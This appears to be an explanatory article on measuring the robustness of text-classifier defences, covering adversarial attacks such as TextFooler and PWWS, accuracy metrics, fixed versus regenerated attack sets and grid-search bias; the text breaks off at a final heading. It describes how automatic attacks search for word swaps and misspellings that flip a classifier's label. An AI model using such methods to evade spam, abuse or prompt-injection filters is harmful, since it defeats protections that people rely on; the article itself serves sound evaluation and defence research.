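# How to measure whether a defence makes a text classifier robust

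## What a text-classifier defence is and how its robustness is scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text a label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier marks a film review as positive or negative, a spam filter separates junk from ordinary mail, and a prompt-injection detector flags text containing instructions meant to hijack a language model. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and return a confidence score for each label along with their answer. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) note in *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers, that spammers were already evading mail filters in the early 2000s. Anyone can now download ready-made attack software.

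A defence is a change to a text classifier, its training or the processing around it that aims to keep its labels correct when someone deliberately alters the input. Researchers usually score a defence by the percentage of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. To interpret that percentage, readers need to know what the attacker could do, how the attack searched for its edits, and which texts the percentage is calculated over.

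### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that the classifier gets it wrong, even though the correct label is still the same. One sentiment classifier in TCAB labels "the acting is amateurish" as negative with 63.7% confidence. Deleting the letter m, which leaves "aateurish", makes it answer positive with 91.2% confidence. Replacing a whole word can have the same effect. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a widely used library of attacks, gives an example from a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. The classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive at 99%, but "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative at 100%.

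An attack succeeds only if the edit leaves the text's correct label unchanged. Another attack in TCAB replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", and the classifier answered "positive", which is correct for the edited text. Automatic attacks change the correct label often enough to affect the scores.

A threat model states what the attacker knows, what they can change and what they can spend. A white-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and parameters, and can directly compute how changing each word would affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send in texts and see the output. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, consider the black-box case more realistic, since most commercial classifiers run on a company's servers. In Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), *Is BERT Really Robust?*,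 the black-box attacker sees confidence scores as well as the label, and the scores guide the search very well. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, note that commercial services limit free use, so a practical attacker has to count queries, which may cost money.

The threat model also specifies the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label. The two goals are the same when there are only two labels. Often only one type of error is worth an attacker's effort. When Asthana and colleagues attacked detectors of abusive language, they altered only the toxic texts, because few people want an innocent comment flagged.

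### How an attack finds its edits

Morris and colleagues take every attack apart into four components, a scheme that the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also adopts:

- a goal function, which decides from the classifier's output whether the attack has succeeded;
- a transformation, which generates candidate edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym or deleting a letter;
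- a set of constraints, which throw out candidates that stray too far from the original, for instance by capping the number of altered words or demanding a minimum similarity between the old sentence and the new one;
- a search method, which decides what to try and in what order.

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, shows how the parts fit together. It first deletes each word of the text in turn and queries the classifier again. If F(X) is the confidence in the correct label for the full text, the importance of word w is

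F(X) − F(X without w),

with an extra term for the case where the deletion alone flips the label. TextFooler then takes the most important word, skipping function words such as "the", and collects up to 50 near-synonyms from a word embedding (a table of vectors in which words of similar meaning lie close together). It keeps those with the same part of speech, puts each into the sentence, and drops any that push a sentence-similarity score below a threshold. If one of the remaining candidates flips the label, the attack stops there, choosing the most similar candidate if several do. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word. This is a greedy search: it settles one word at a time and does not go back. It is enough to do great damage. Against a BERT classifier of IMDB film reviews, Jin and colleagues cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while altering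 6.1% of the words, with 1,134 queries per text on average.

Four other attacks recur throughout the literature, all of them greedy.

- PWWS, from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, may also swap names of people or places, and orders the words by their importance combined with the damage their best substitute does.
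- TextBugger finds the important sentences and then the important words in them, and for each word picks the most damaging of five edits: an inserted space, a deleted letter, two swapped letters, a look-alike or neighbouring-key character, or a similar word.
- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, masks each word to measure its importance and lets BERT propose replacements that fit the context.
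- DeepWordBug, the attack of Gao and colleagues, misspells the highest-scoring words ("heart" becomes "herat"), which works because many classifiers map every word outside their vocabulary to one and the same "unknown" vector.

The same named attack may be allowed to make different changes to a text in different experiments. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of defences, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran PWWS with neighbours from a word embedding instead of the original WordNet synonyms. For this reason, TextAttack's developers advise against comparing the default versions of the attacks in their library. A higher success rate may result from a better search, better substitutes or looser constraints.

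### Kinds of defence

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) sorts defences into three main families: adversarial training, perturbation control, and certification, meaning methods that come with a proof of robustness. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) adds regularisation as a fourth. When measuring robustness, it helps to ask where the defence intervenes, because that determines what the attack has to overcome.

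Adversarial training trains a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels, without changing the classifier's structure. In Morris and colleagues' version, the classifier first trains on ordinary text. An attack then produces an altered version of each training text to replace the original, and runs again periodically because the classifier's weaknesses change. In their test on a small classifier trained on 3,000 film-review sentences, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, but accuracy on unaltered text fell from 77.30% to 61.85%. Generating text attacks during training is slow, so methods such as PGD and FreeLB perturb the word vectors instead of the words.

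Other defences change the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compares several. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to the others, Flooding-X holds the loss near a preset level, and temperature scaling softens the predicted probabilities during training. All three curb overconfidence without needing a list of synonyms or a particular attack to train against.

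A detector tries to distinguish texts altered to fool the classifier from benign data, which are ordinary inputs without such alterations. The baseline detector in TCAB, which combines BERT features with hand-made ones, gets this right 91.7% of the time on average. A detector can also flag benign texts, so its score has to include a false positive rate.

Rewriting defences are meant to undo an attacker's edits before the text reaches the classifier. The simplest example is a spell-checker. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained the language model T5 to turn the output of TextFooler, an attack, back into the original sentence. The training data included partly altered texts from intermediate steps of the attack, as well as unaltered sentences, which the rewriter should leave as they are. The classifier isn't changed, so the same rewriter can be used with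 several classifiers.

The last group makes many randomised copies of the input, classifies each and takes a vote. SAFER substitutes random synonyms, Sample Shielding classifies random portions of the text, and RanMASK hides random words. The randomisation is meant to remove a carefully chosen edit from most copies, but it also removes information that the classifier needs. In the MNLI dataset, the classifier has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and guessing among the three labels would give about 33% accuracy. Gupta and colleagues found that Sample Shielding lowered accuracy on unaltered MNLI text from 83.5% to 41.4%.

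### Training, validation and test data

Each of these defences has settings, so the evaluation needs to split the data as in any other machine learning experiment. Researchers fit the classifier's weights on the training data, choose hyperparameters on the validation data, and should use the test data only for the final score. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training or use, such as a learning rate or a noise level.

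Wang and Lin's setup is typical. They used 6,920 sentences from the sentiment dataset SST-2 for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. They tried three learning rates and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. When several candidates are compared this way, the winner has usually benefited partly from luck, so its validation score tends to be too high. Testing it on new texts removes this bias, unless the test data influenced any earlier choice, even informally.

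One source sentence may yield dozens of adversarial examples. If some land in the training data and others in the test data, the classifier can score well by recognising the sentence. Asthana and colleagues avoid this by keeping all successful attacks on the same source text in the same portion of the data. The division is less clean in Gupta and colleagues' work, which reports SST-2 results on the validation set because the source benchmark does not publish its test set. This practice is common and understandable, but it leaves no untouched data if the validation set was also used to choose settings.

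### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and adversarial accuracy

Suppose the test set has 1,000 texts and the classifier gets 920 of them right. The attack targets only those 920, because the classifier already gets the other 80 wrong. If the attack turns 690 of the 920 into errors, the classifier still gets 230 right.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 920 / 1,000 | 92% |
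| Attack success rate | 690 / 920 | 75% |
| Adversarial accuracy, as a share of all test texts | 230 / 1,000 | 23% |
| Adversarial accuracy, as 100 minus attack success rate | 100 − 75 | 25% |

The last two rows carry the same name in different papers. Li, Xu and colleagues and Wang and Lin count correct answers among all test texts and call the result accuracy under attack. Gupta and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the attack success rate, which is the share of survivors among the texts that the classifier had right to begin with. The two are easy to convert:

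share of all test texts = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Here the accuracy under attack is 0.92 × 0.25 = 0.23. The choice of convention makes little difference for an accurate classifier. Li, Xu and colleagues report that an undefended BERT classifier has a clean accuracy of 94.5% and that TextBugger has a 75.0% success rate against it. The classifier's accuracy under attack is 23.5%, and the other convention would give 25.0%.

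The choice of denominator for adversarial accuracy matters a good deal when the defence damages clean accuracy. For Sample Shielding on MNLI under BAE, another attack that gets its substitute words from BERT, Gupta and colleagues report an adversarial accuracy of 41.7% with the defence and 19.3% without it, so robustness seems to have doubled. But 41.7% is slightly above the defended classifier's clean accuracy of 41.4%, which a share of all test texts could exceed only by chance. Their definition implies multiplying by clean accuracy to get the share of all test texts, which gives about 17.3% with the defence and 16.1% without. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from dropping the texts that the defended classifier already got wrong before the attack. Gupta and colleagues do print the clean accuracy in the same table and remark that it is close to random. Wang and Lin argue more generally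 that a low attack success rate is misleading unless one also looks at accuracy before the attack.

From here on, "adversarial accuracy" means the share calculated over all test texts. This is the safer of the two measures because it counts every error, whether or not an attacker caused it.

Many papers also report the average number of queries the attack made per text. A higher number suggests that the classifier is harder to attack. In the benchmark of Li, Xu and colleagues, training on adversarial examples raised TextFooler's average from 317 queries to 405, and accuracy under attack rose from 19.1% to 38.6%.

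### Why an attack can only give an upper bound

All these figures describe what happened when a particular attack ran. What the user of a classifier wants to know is how many texts it would get right whatever the attacker did within the rules. Let f be the classifier, xᵢ the i-th of n test texts and yᵢ its correct label. Let S(xᵢ) be the set of all versions of xᵢ that the threat model permits and that keep the label, including xᵢ itself. The true robust accuracy is then

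R = (1/n) Σᵢ min over x′ in S(xᵢ) of 1[f(x′) = yᵢ]

The term 1[f(x′) = yᵢ] equals 1 when the classifier labels x′ correctly and 0 otherwise. Taking the minimum over S(xᵢ) means that a text scores 1 only if the classifier labels every permitted version of it correctly.

Nobody can compute this minimum by trying every allowed text, because there are too many. In the benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, news stories average 44 words, and the attacker may replace up to 30% of them, with up to 50 candidates for each word. Replacing 13 words in an average story can give more than 10³² texts, before the similarity check removes some. The benchmark allows the attack only 50 × 44 = 2,200 queries for a story of that length.

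So the attack examines a small subset A(xᵢ) of S(xᵢ) and reports the minimum over that. Removing candidates from a minimum can leave it where it was or raise it, but cannot lower it. This holds for each text and therefore for the average:

adversarial accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over x′ in A(xᵢ) of 1[f(x′) = yᵢ] ≥ R

In the example with 1,000 texts, the 690 flips show that the classifier can be fooled on those texts, provided the edits really kept the label. The attack found no damaging edit for the 230 survivors, but there may be one that it didn't try. The experiment therefore establishes only that R lies between 0% and 23%. Running a second attack and counting only the texts that survive both can lower the upper figure but never raise it.

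An experiment by Ren and colleagues shows how loose the bound can be. They used WordNet synonyms to attack a small neural network that classifies IMDB reviews with a clean accuracy of 86.55%. Random swaps left an accuracy of 45.36%. Going through the text from first word to last and choosing the most damaging synonym each time left 10.00%, and starting with the most important words left 9.64%. PWWS left 5.50%, though it could also swap names, which gave it a somewhat larger set of edits to choose from. Someone who had run only the random attack could have reported that the network withstands synonym substitution on almost half of all reviews, which would have overstated its robustness by at least 35 percentage points.

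Anything that weakens the attack raises the robustness score, even if the classifier has not improved, and you can't tell from the score alone whether the attack got weaker or the classifier got better. When robustness is overstated, this is almost always why. A defence may also weaken one particular attack by accident, so researchers design adaptive attacks with the defence in mind.

Establishing a lower bound on R requires a proof. Some certified defences compute, layer by layer, the range of outputs that a network can produce over all permitted synonym swaps. Others derive a guarantee from the statistics of a vote over randomised copies of the text. The share of test texts with a valid certificate is a lower bound on R, but only for the set S used in the proof. Every certified method that Li, Xu and colleagues compare, except RanMASK, makes what they consider an unrealistic assumption,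 that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use.

For defences without a certificate, we have only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and comparing two upper bounds does not show which defence is more robust. If one classifier correctly classifies 40% of the test texts under TextFooler and another 30%, the first may be more robust, or TextFooler's search may work less well against it.

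## Fixed attack sets compared with attacks regenerated for each model

A classifier's score under attack depends on which classifier the attack queried to choose its edits. Some researchers attack an undefended classifier once, save the altered texts, and test every later classifier on them. Others run the attack again on each classifier they test. The two methods can give scores that differ by 75 percentage points for the same classifier.

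### The two procedures

To make a fixed attack set, a researcher trains a classifier without any defence and runs an attack such as TextFooler against it, starting from each test text. The researcher saves the texts the attack returns, along with their correct labels. Every other classifier then labels the saved texts, and its score is the share it gets right. The attack never queries those other classifiers.

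For a regenerated attack, the researcher finishes training classifier g, then runs the same attack with the same settings against g and scores g on the texts the attack returns. Testing ten classifiers takes ten runs and produces ten different sets of altered texts from the same originals.

Let a(x, f) be the text that the attack returns when it starts from x and searches against f. Then, over n test texts,

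fixed-set score of g = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[g(a(xᵢ, f₀)) = yᵢ]

regenerated score of g = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[g(a(xᵢ, g)) = yᵢ]

The two scores are the same when g is f₀.

Si, Zhang and colleagues named the procedures static attack evaluation and targeted attack evaluation in *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020, revised 2021). "Targeted" here means that the attack searches against the model under test, not that it aims for a chosen wrong label. Both attacks in their experiments accept any wrong label.

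Both procedures were common at the time. Si and colleagues list the paper that introduced PWWS among those with a fixed set, and the BERT-Attack paper among those that regenerated attacks for each model. Some papers did not specify the procedure, so Si and colleagues had to email the authors. The results table can also help, because if the average number of queries differs between defended models, the attack must have run against each of them.

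### Changing only the random seed

Si and colleagues tested the two procedures on models with no defence. They fine-tuned BERT on the sentiment datasets SST-2 and IMDB, attacked it with PWWS and TextFooler, and saved the results as fixed sets. Then they fine-tuned BERT twice more on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which affects such things as the order of the training texts. They did the same with RoBERTa, a similar model. They used all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences but only 488 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, because attacking all the reviews was too slow.

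The table gives accuracy in percent, with the two reseeded models separated by a slash.

| Model, dataset and attack | Original model | Reseeded models, fixed set | Reseeded models, regenerated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2, PWWS | 19.17 | 44.98 / 45.63 | 18.73 / 20.26 |
| BERT, SST-2, TextFooler | 5.66 | 45.36 / 45.80 | 3.46 / 2.97 |
| BERT, IMDB, PWWS | 23.36 | 69.88 / 65.78 | 25.61 / 30.12 |
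| BERT, IMDB, TextFooler | 3.48 | 76.64 / 76.23 | 1.64 / 2.46 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2, PWWS | 25.48 | 50.47 / 50.69 | 31.03 / 32.13 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2, TextFooler | 3.29 | 41.63 / 40.91 | 5.82 / 9.34 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, PWWS | 15.98 | 65.57 / 73.36 | 27.46 / 17.21 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, TextFooler | 1.84 | 77.46 / 76.64 | 3.48 / 2.87 |

Changing the seed raised accuracy on the fixed sets by 25 to 76 points, but most of the reseeded models did about as badly as the original when the attack was rerun against them. Clean accuracy hardly changed. For BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, fixed-set accuracy rose from 3.48% to 76.64%, which on its own would look like the result of a very successful defence.

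Si and colleagues also tried a simple form of adversarial training, which adds saved adversarial examples to the training data. These models did well on the fixed sets and poorly against regenerated attacks. Si and colleagues conclude that the method is "actually ineffective" against regenerated attacks, but their results are more mixed. For RoBERTa under a regenerated PWWS attack, adversarial training lowered accuracy on IMDB from 28.07% to 24.80% but raised it on the news dataset AG News from 47.50% to 66.97%.

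Their new defence also trains on blends of pairs of examples. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB under regenerated TextFooler attacks from 6.35% to 51.84%. A different random seed cannot explain that gain, since no undefended RoBERTa model in these experiments scored above 6.35% on this test.

### Why the saved examples stop working

The attack picked each saved text because it fooled f₀. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so the text it returns is often only just on the wrong side of f₀'s decision boundary. Retraining shifts the boundary a little, and many of these texts end up back on the right side. Other texts would still fool the new model, but nobody has searched for them.

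An attack that examines fewer candidates tends to give a looser upper bound on robust accuracy. The attack may have examined hundreds of candidates per text for f₀, but a fixed set tests g on only one per text, which was chosen for another model. If the edits kept the labels, the fixed-set score is still a valid upper bound on g's robust accuracy, but it is very loose.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every test text has 100 permitted edits, and each edit fools any given model with probability 2%, independently across edits and models. The attack on a text fails only if all 100 edits fail, which has probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so f₀ has an accuracy of 13% under attack. The fixed set contains one saved edit for each of the other 87% of texts. A second model that is exactly as fragile is fooled by only 2% of those edits, so it scores about 98% on the fixed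 set. If the same edits fooled both models, the second would also score 13%.

Real models are somewhere in between, because some adversarial examples transfer, meaning that they also fool models they weren't made against. For BERT on SST-2, PWWS turned about 73% of all test texts into errors. The first reseeded model scored 26 points higher on the same texts, so roughly a third of the successful examples no longer worked. On IMDB with TextFooler, nearly four fifths no longer worked. Reviews are much longer than SST-2 sentences and allow more possible edits, which may be why the attack's edits there were more specific to one model. Some of the apparent transfer may also come from edits that changed the correct label, since every accurate model would then appear to make an error.

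Earlier work had already found that adversarial examples transfer only partly between models. Jin and colleagues reported moderate transfer for TextFooler, with less for text classification than for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020), Yuan, Zheng and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find a group of source models that together yield examples that fool almost all existing models. How hard a fixed set is for a new classifier therefore depends a great deal on which models its makers attacked.

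### Comparing a defence with a reseeded model

Suppose a researcher adds a defence to BERT and the result scores 50% on the fixed SST-2 set made with PWWS. Next to the original model's 19.17%, the defence seems to have gained 31 points. But most defences that change training require a new training run, and Si and colleagues' two reseeded models reached about 45% without any defence. At most 5 points are left for the defence to explain. The comparison to make is

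gain on the fixed set = score of the defended model − score of an undefended model retrained with a new seed

The original model should not be the baseline, because the fixed set was built from texts it misclassified. A paper that reports a gain on such a set without a baseline retrained with a different random seed has not shown that the defence had any effect.

The remaining gain may not be robustness either. A defence usually changes training more than a new seed does, through extra data or a different loss, and this may move the decision boundary further from where the saved examples were aimed. A better control includes every change the defence makes except the one that is supposed to help. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and Akhil P, 2026) sets up such a control for Laya, a model that picks one of several named options for a text. The adversarially trained versions had 761 extra training rows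 with attacks added, and the control had the same rows without the attacks.

Khan and Akhil P also retrained one of their Laya models with a second seed, and the two models' scores differed by an average of only 1.1 points across 13 families of attack. The explanation by selection would account for the apparent conflict with Si and colleagues' result. Khan and Akhil P wrote all their edits before running any model, so no model's errors influenced the choice, and two equally fragile models should fail about equally often. The comparison is not a clean test of this explanation, because the two studies also used different models, data and kinds of edit.

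Regenerated attacks also need several seeds, because scores vary between runs. The three undefended RoBERTa models in the table scored 15.98%, 27.46% and 17.21% on IMDB under PWWS, each attacked afresh. With one run per condition, a defence with no effect could easily appear to gain or lose 10 points.

Whether to *train* on a fixed set is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained a small neural network on tabular income data. Under a fresh attack, its balanced accuracy (the average over the two classes) was 4.45% when it was trained on saved attacks and 74.20% when the attacks were regenerated during training. Si and colleagues found the opposite with text: one version of their defence fell from 41.85% to 28.78% under PWWS on SST-2 when they regenerated the training attacks in every pass over the data. They suspect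 that attacks on a half-trained model produce less useful examples.

### What fixed sets are good for

Fixed attack sets require far fewer queries than attacks regenerated for each model. TextFooler needed 1,134 queries per review against BERT on IMDB. At that rate, attacking all 25,000 test reviews would take about 28 million queries for each classifier, while testing each one on a saved set takes 25,000. Fixed sets also make tests easier to repeat, because two laboratories can use exactly the same texts even if their versions of the attack software differ.

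People can also check a fixed set by hand. AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of the GLUE collection of language tasks, draws on 14 attack methods, according to *Robustness Over Time* (2023), and its makers filtered the examples automatically and with human judges. Regenerated attacks produce new texts each time, so the checking would have to start over.

Attacks written by people often have to be reused as a fixed set. The ANLI dataset, for example, consists of sentence pairs that annotators wrote to fool a model, and hiring annotators again for every new classifier is rarely practical. The same applies to public collections of jailbreak and injection prompts.

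Having people write the examples doesn't remove the selection problem. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) mainly studied test sets made by filtering out the examples that a chosen "adversary" model found easy. They repeated this with 18 adversaries, and the ranking of the tested models could change with the choice of adversary. The filter also kept too many examples on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparison depended on the most doubtful labels. In smaller experiments on ANLI and on AdversarialQA, a set of questions also written to fool models, performance again fell more for the adversary model than for the others.

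If a classifier mislabels many of the texts in a fixed attack set, it has a real weakness, provided the set's own labels are correct. High accuracy shows only that the classifier withstands those particular texts, and a new attack may still reduce its accuracy to near zero.

A fixed set is the right test when the attacker cannot query the target and instead practises on a public model, then sends whatever worked there. A set made against that public model reproduces the attack. Khan and Akhil P think such an attack is plausible against companies that fine-tune their own copy of Laya. Over 45 kinds of attack, the success rates on the public model and on a fine-tuned version had a rank correlation of 0.95. A good result supports a claim of resistance to that kind of attacker only, so the test is relevant only if the defence has to face one.

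A fixed set also suits comparisons over time. *Robustness Over Time*, for example, tests successive versions of the same language models on AdvGLUE. If no version was a source model for the set, none has f₀'s special disadvantage. Small differences between versions can still arise by chance.

Building the fixed set from attacks on several models makes it less specific to any one of them. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) attacked BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and focused on examples that all three got wrong. They used these examples to test a defence that classifies a text by its similarity to learned typical examples, and also attacked each model directly. Even after this screening, every model they tested correctly labelled at least 85.9% of the fixed IMDB texts made with TextFooler. But when they ran TextFooler directly against the three undefended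 models in their comparison, it succeeded on more than 99% of reviews.

Their figures also show that a fixed set can hide an improvement. The defence lowered TextFooler's success rate on IMDB by 20 to 27 points when the attack was run directly against each model, depending on the underlying model. It raised accuracy on the fixed set by less than 3 points, because the undefended models already classified most of those texts correctly.

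### Fixed sets in recent evaluations

Fixed sets remain common in tests of large language models. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists AdvGLUE and its successor AdvGLUE++ as standard benchmarks. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a service for testing the safety of language models, includes 576 AdvGLUE prompts in its robustness score.

Scores on a fixed attack set also depend on which models the attacks were made against. *DecodingTrust* (2023) built AdvGLUE++ by attacking three open models, Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the resulting texts. GPT-4 averaged 55.64% on the texts made against Alpaca. An attack that searched for GPT-4's own weaknesses could have produced a much lower score.

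This becomes a problem when researchers use a fixed attack set to claim that a change to the model made it more robust. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) studied low-rank compression, which shrinks a language model by replacing its large weight matrices with products of smaller ones. It measured how much lower accuracy was on AdvGLUE++ than on ordinary GLUE texts, and concluded that compression generally improves adversarial robustness. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same, LLaMA-2 13B's accuracy dropped by 37.51 points before compression and by 5.63 points after one of the milder compressions.

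Asante and colleagues offer the theoretical explanation that compression makes the weight matrices less sensitive to small changes. But the three source models of AdvGLUE++ are all derived from the first LLaMA, and compression may make LLaMA-2 less similar to them, so that fewer of the saved attacks work on it. The drop in accuracy from ordinary to adversarial text can also shrink because accuracy on ordinary text has fallen.

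The paper contains something close to a reseeding control. Fine-tuning the same model on mathematics problems, which is not intended as a defence, reduced the QQP drop to 6.76 points, almost as much as compression did. On MNLI, the same compression raised the drop from 6.80 to 18.20 points. Since changes unrelated to robustness can shift the AdvGLUE++ scores this much, the scores are weak evidence that compression helps. Generating new attacks against each compressed model would be a much better test.

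Regenerating the attack texts for each model doesn't change the method that produces them. TextFooler searches in the same way whether or not there is a spell-checker in front of the classifier, and an attacker who knows about the spell-checker could do better. Work on prompt injection often uses "static" to draw this second distinction, between fixed attacks and adaptive attacks designed around the defence. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports results for both kinds of attack.

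## Choosing a defence's settings by grid search on benign and adversarial data

Almost every defence has settings to choose, such as how many words to hide or how large a perturbation to train against. Changing them often raises accuracy on ordinary text while lowering accuracy under attack, or the reverse. Researchers usually try a list of values and keep the one that scores best, which can inflate a defence's published score even when they regenerate every attack for every model.

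### How a grid search works

A grid search tries every combination of values from a list. *Deepfake Text Detection* (2022), a study of programs that recognise machine-written text, used one to tune a detector built on logistic regression. The list had three solvers, one type of penalty and five penalty strengths, which makes 15 combinations. The software fitted the detector with each combination and kept the best.

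For a classifier that has to withstand attacks, the search goes like this:

1. List the values to try.
2. Train the classifier with each combination, or only reconfigure it if the setting has no effect on training.
3. Measure each version's clean accuracy on validation texts, then attack it and measure its adversarial accuracy on the same texts.
4. Select one version by a rule chosen in advance.
5. Run that version once on the test data.

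The attacks in step 3 account for much of the computation. The attack has to run afresh against each version, because a fixed attack set would favour settings that resist only the saved examples. At TextFooler's 1,134 queries per IMDB review, attacking 200 reviews under 20 settings would take about 4.5 million queries. If the defence classifies 100 copies of each text and takes a vote, each query requires 100 classifications.

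Grid search is slow, so researchers tend to use small validation samples and short lists of values for each setting. They can also save time by trying random combinations until a time limit runs out, as *FireBERT* (2020) did for a family of defences built around BERT.

### Why the search needs both kinds of data

Suppose a defence like RanMASK hides random words in copies of a text and takes a vote on the label. These are made-up validation scores, in percent, for six settings.

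| Words hidden | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 12 |
| 10% (setting A) | 94 | 40 |
| 20% | 91 | 44 |
| 30% (setting B) | 88 | 50 |
| 40% | 84 | 49 |
| 60% | 74 | 52 |

Hiding words does not help a classifier on benign texts, so a researcher who chooses settings by clean accuracy alone will hide none, which amounts to having no defence.

The same thing can happen when choosing between defences. Wang and Lin tested eight of them on MRPC, where the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. With BERT as the classifier, FreeLB had the highest clean accuracy, 85.45%, but its accuracy fell to 11.48% under the TextFooler attack. Their own defence, TTSO++, had 83.48% clean accuracy and 42.49% under attack. Choosing FreeLB over TTSO++ for its clean accuracy would therefore have gained about 2 points on clean text and lost about 31 under attack.

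Choosing the setting by adversarial accuracy alone leads to hiding 60% of the words, and the classifier then gets a quarter of ordinary texts wrong. This criterion could even favour a program that always answers "positive". If a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative texts, that program scores 50% under any attack, because no edit can change its answer. SST-2 is close to this balance, and Wang and Lin's best result there with BERT under TextFooler was 43.27%. Choosing a detector's threshold only by how many attacks it catches has the same problem, since a detector that flags every text never misses an attack.

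### Three selection rules

The simplest way to use both scores is to take a weighted average:

score = w × clean accuracy + (1 − w) × adversarial accuracy

Setting A scores 94w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 54w, and setting B scores 88w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 38w. The two are equal when 16w = 10, so B wins below w = 0.625 and A wins above it. With equal weights, B leads 69 to 67, and at w = 0.75, A leads 80.5 to 78.5. Someone who picks w after seeing the scores can make either setting win.

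The weight has a natural meaning if all errors cost the same. If a share q of the incoming texts are attacks like the one in the search, the expected accuracy is the weighted score with w = 1 − q. B is then the better choice only if attacks make up more than 37.5% of the texts. When errors on attacked texts cost more, B can be better with far fewer attacks. If 1% of texts are attacks, the extra cost has to be about 59-fold, because B loses 6 points on the other 99% and gains 10 points on the 1%:

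(0.99 × 6) / (0.01 × 10) = 59.4

Choosing by weighted average can also miss a sensible compromise. In the example, hiding 20% of the words doesn't have the highest average at any weight. It comes closest at w = 0.625, where it scores 73.4 and both A and B score 73.75. Yet compared with A, it gains 4 points under attack and loses 3 on ordinary text, which some users would gladly accept.

Another rule limits the loss of clean accuracy and selects the setting with the best adversarial accuracy within that limit. The undefended classifier in the example has a clean accuracy of 95%. If the permitted loss is 2 points, the rule selects A; if it is 4 points, the 20% setting; and if it is 7 points, B. A limit is easier than a weight to explain to the people who will use the classifier. In *Pick your Poison*, a study of attacks on the training data of image classifiers, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023)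 allowed a loss of 2 points. They knew of no other paper on such defences that stated its limit.

A hard limit of 2 points on the loss in clean accuracy rules out a setting that loses 2.1, however robust it is. With SST-2's 872 validation sentences and a clean accuracy of 92%, the standard error of that accuracy is about 0.9 points, so a setting near the limit may pass on one sample and fail on another.

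The Pareto frontier is the set of all settings that no other setting beats, where beating a setting means being at least as good on both scores and better on one. In the example, only the 40% setting is not on the frontier, because B is better on both scores. The frontier shows how much performance on benign data is lost for each gain in robustness, but the user still has to choose a setting from it.

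Researchers can also compare two defences by the area under their frontiers, but the comparison is fair only if both had about the same number of runs. A frontier consists of the best points, so extra runs tend to push it outwards by luck alone.

### Selection on noise

Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that make no real difference: under every one of them, the classifier's true adversarial accuracy is 40%. The researcher scores each on 200 examples. The standard error of each score is

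√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The setting with that score would therefore get about 46.5% in the grid search, but on new texts it would average 40%, like the other 19.

The size of the effect depends on the number of settings compared and the number of examples. With 5 settings, the best score would average about 44%, and with 100 settings, about 48.7%. With 20 settings and 1,000 examples, it would average about 42.9%.

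In a real search, the errors in the scores are correlated because every setting is tested on the same texts. A sample with many easy texts raises all the scores together without widening the gaps between them. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.75, the excess halves and the best score averages about 43.2%. The correlation depends on the defence, and researchers can estimate it by resampling the validation texts.

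The bias affects the published result if a paper reports the validation score, or if the researcher runs all the settings on the test data and reports the best score. Random seeds, training checkpoints and versions of the defence, including discarded ones, also count as settings if the researcher chose among them by score.

A researcher can avoid most of this by tuning very little. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022), which introduced Sample Shielding, used 100 samples per text and a sampling rate of 0.3 in all experiments where the attacker did not know about the defence, although other values had done better in preliminary experiments. The reported scores therefore probably understate what the defence could achieve against those attacks, which is a safer error than overstating it.

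### Tuning and testing on the same attack

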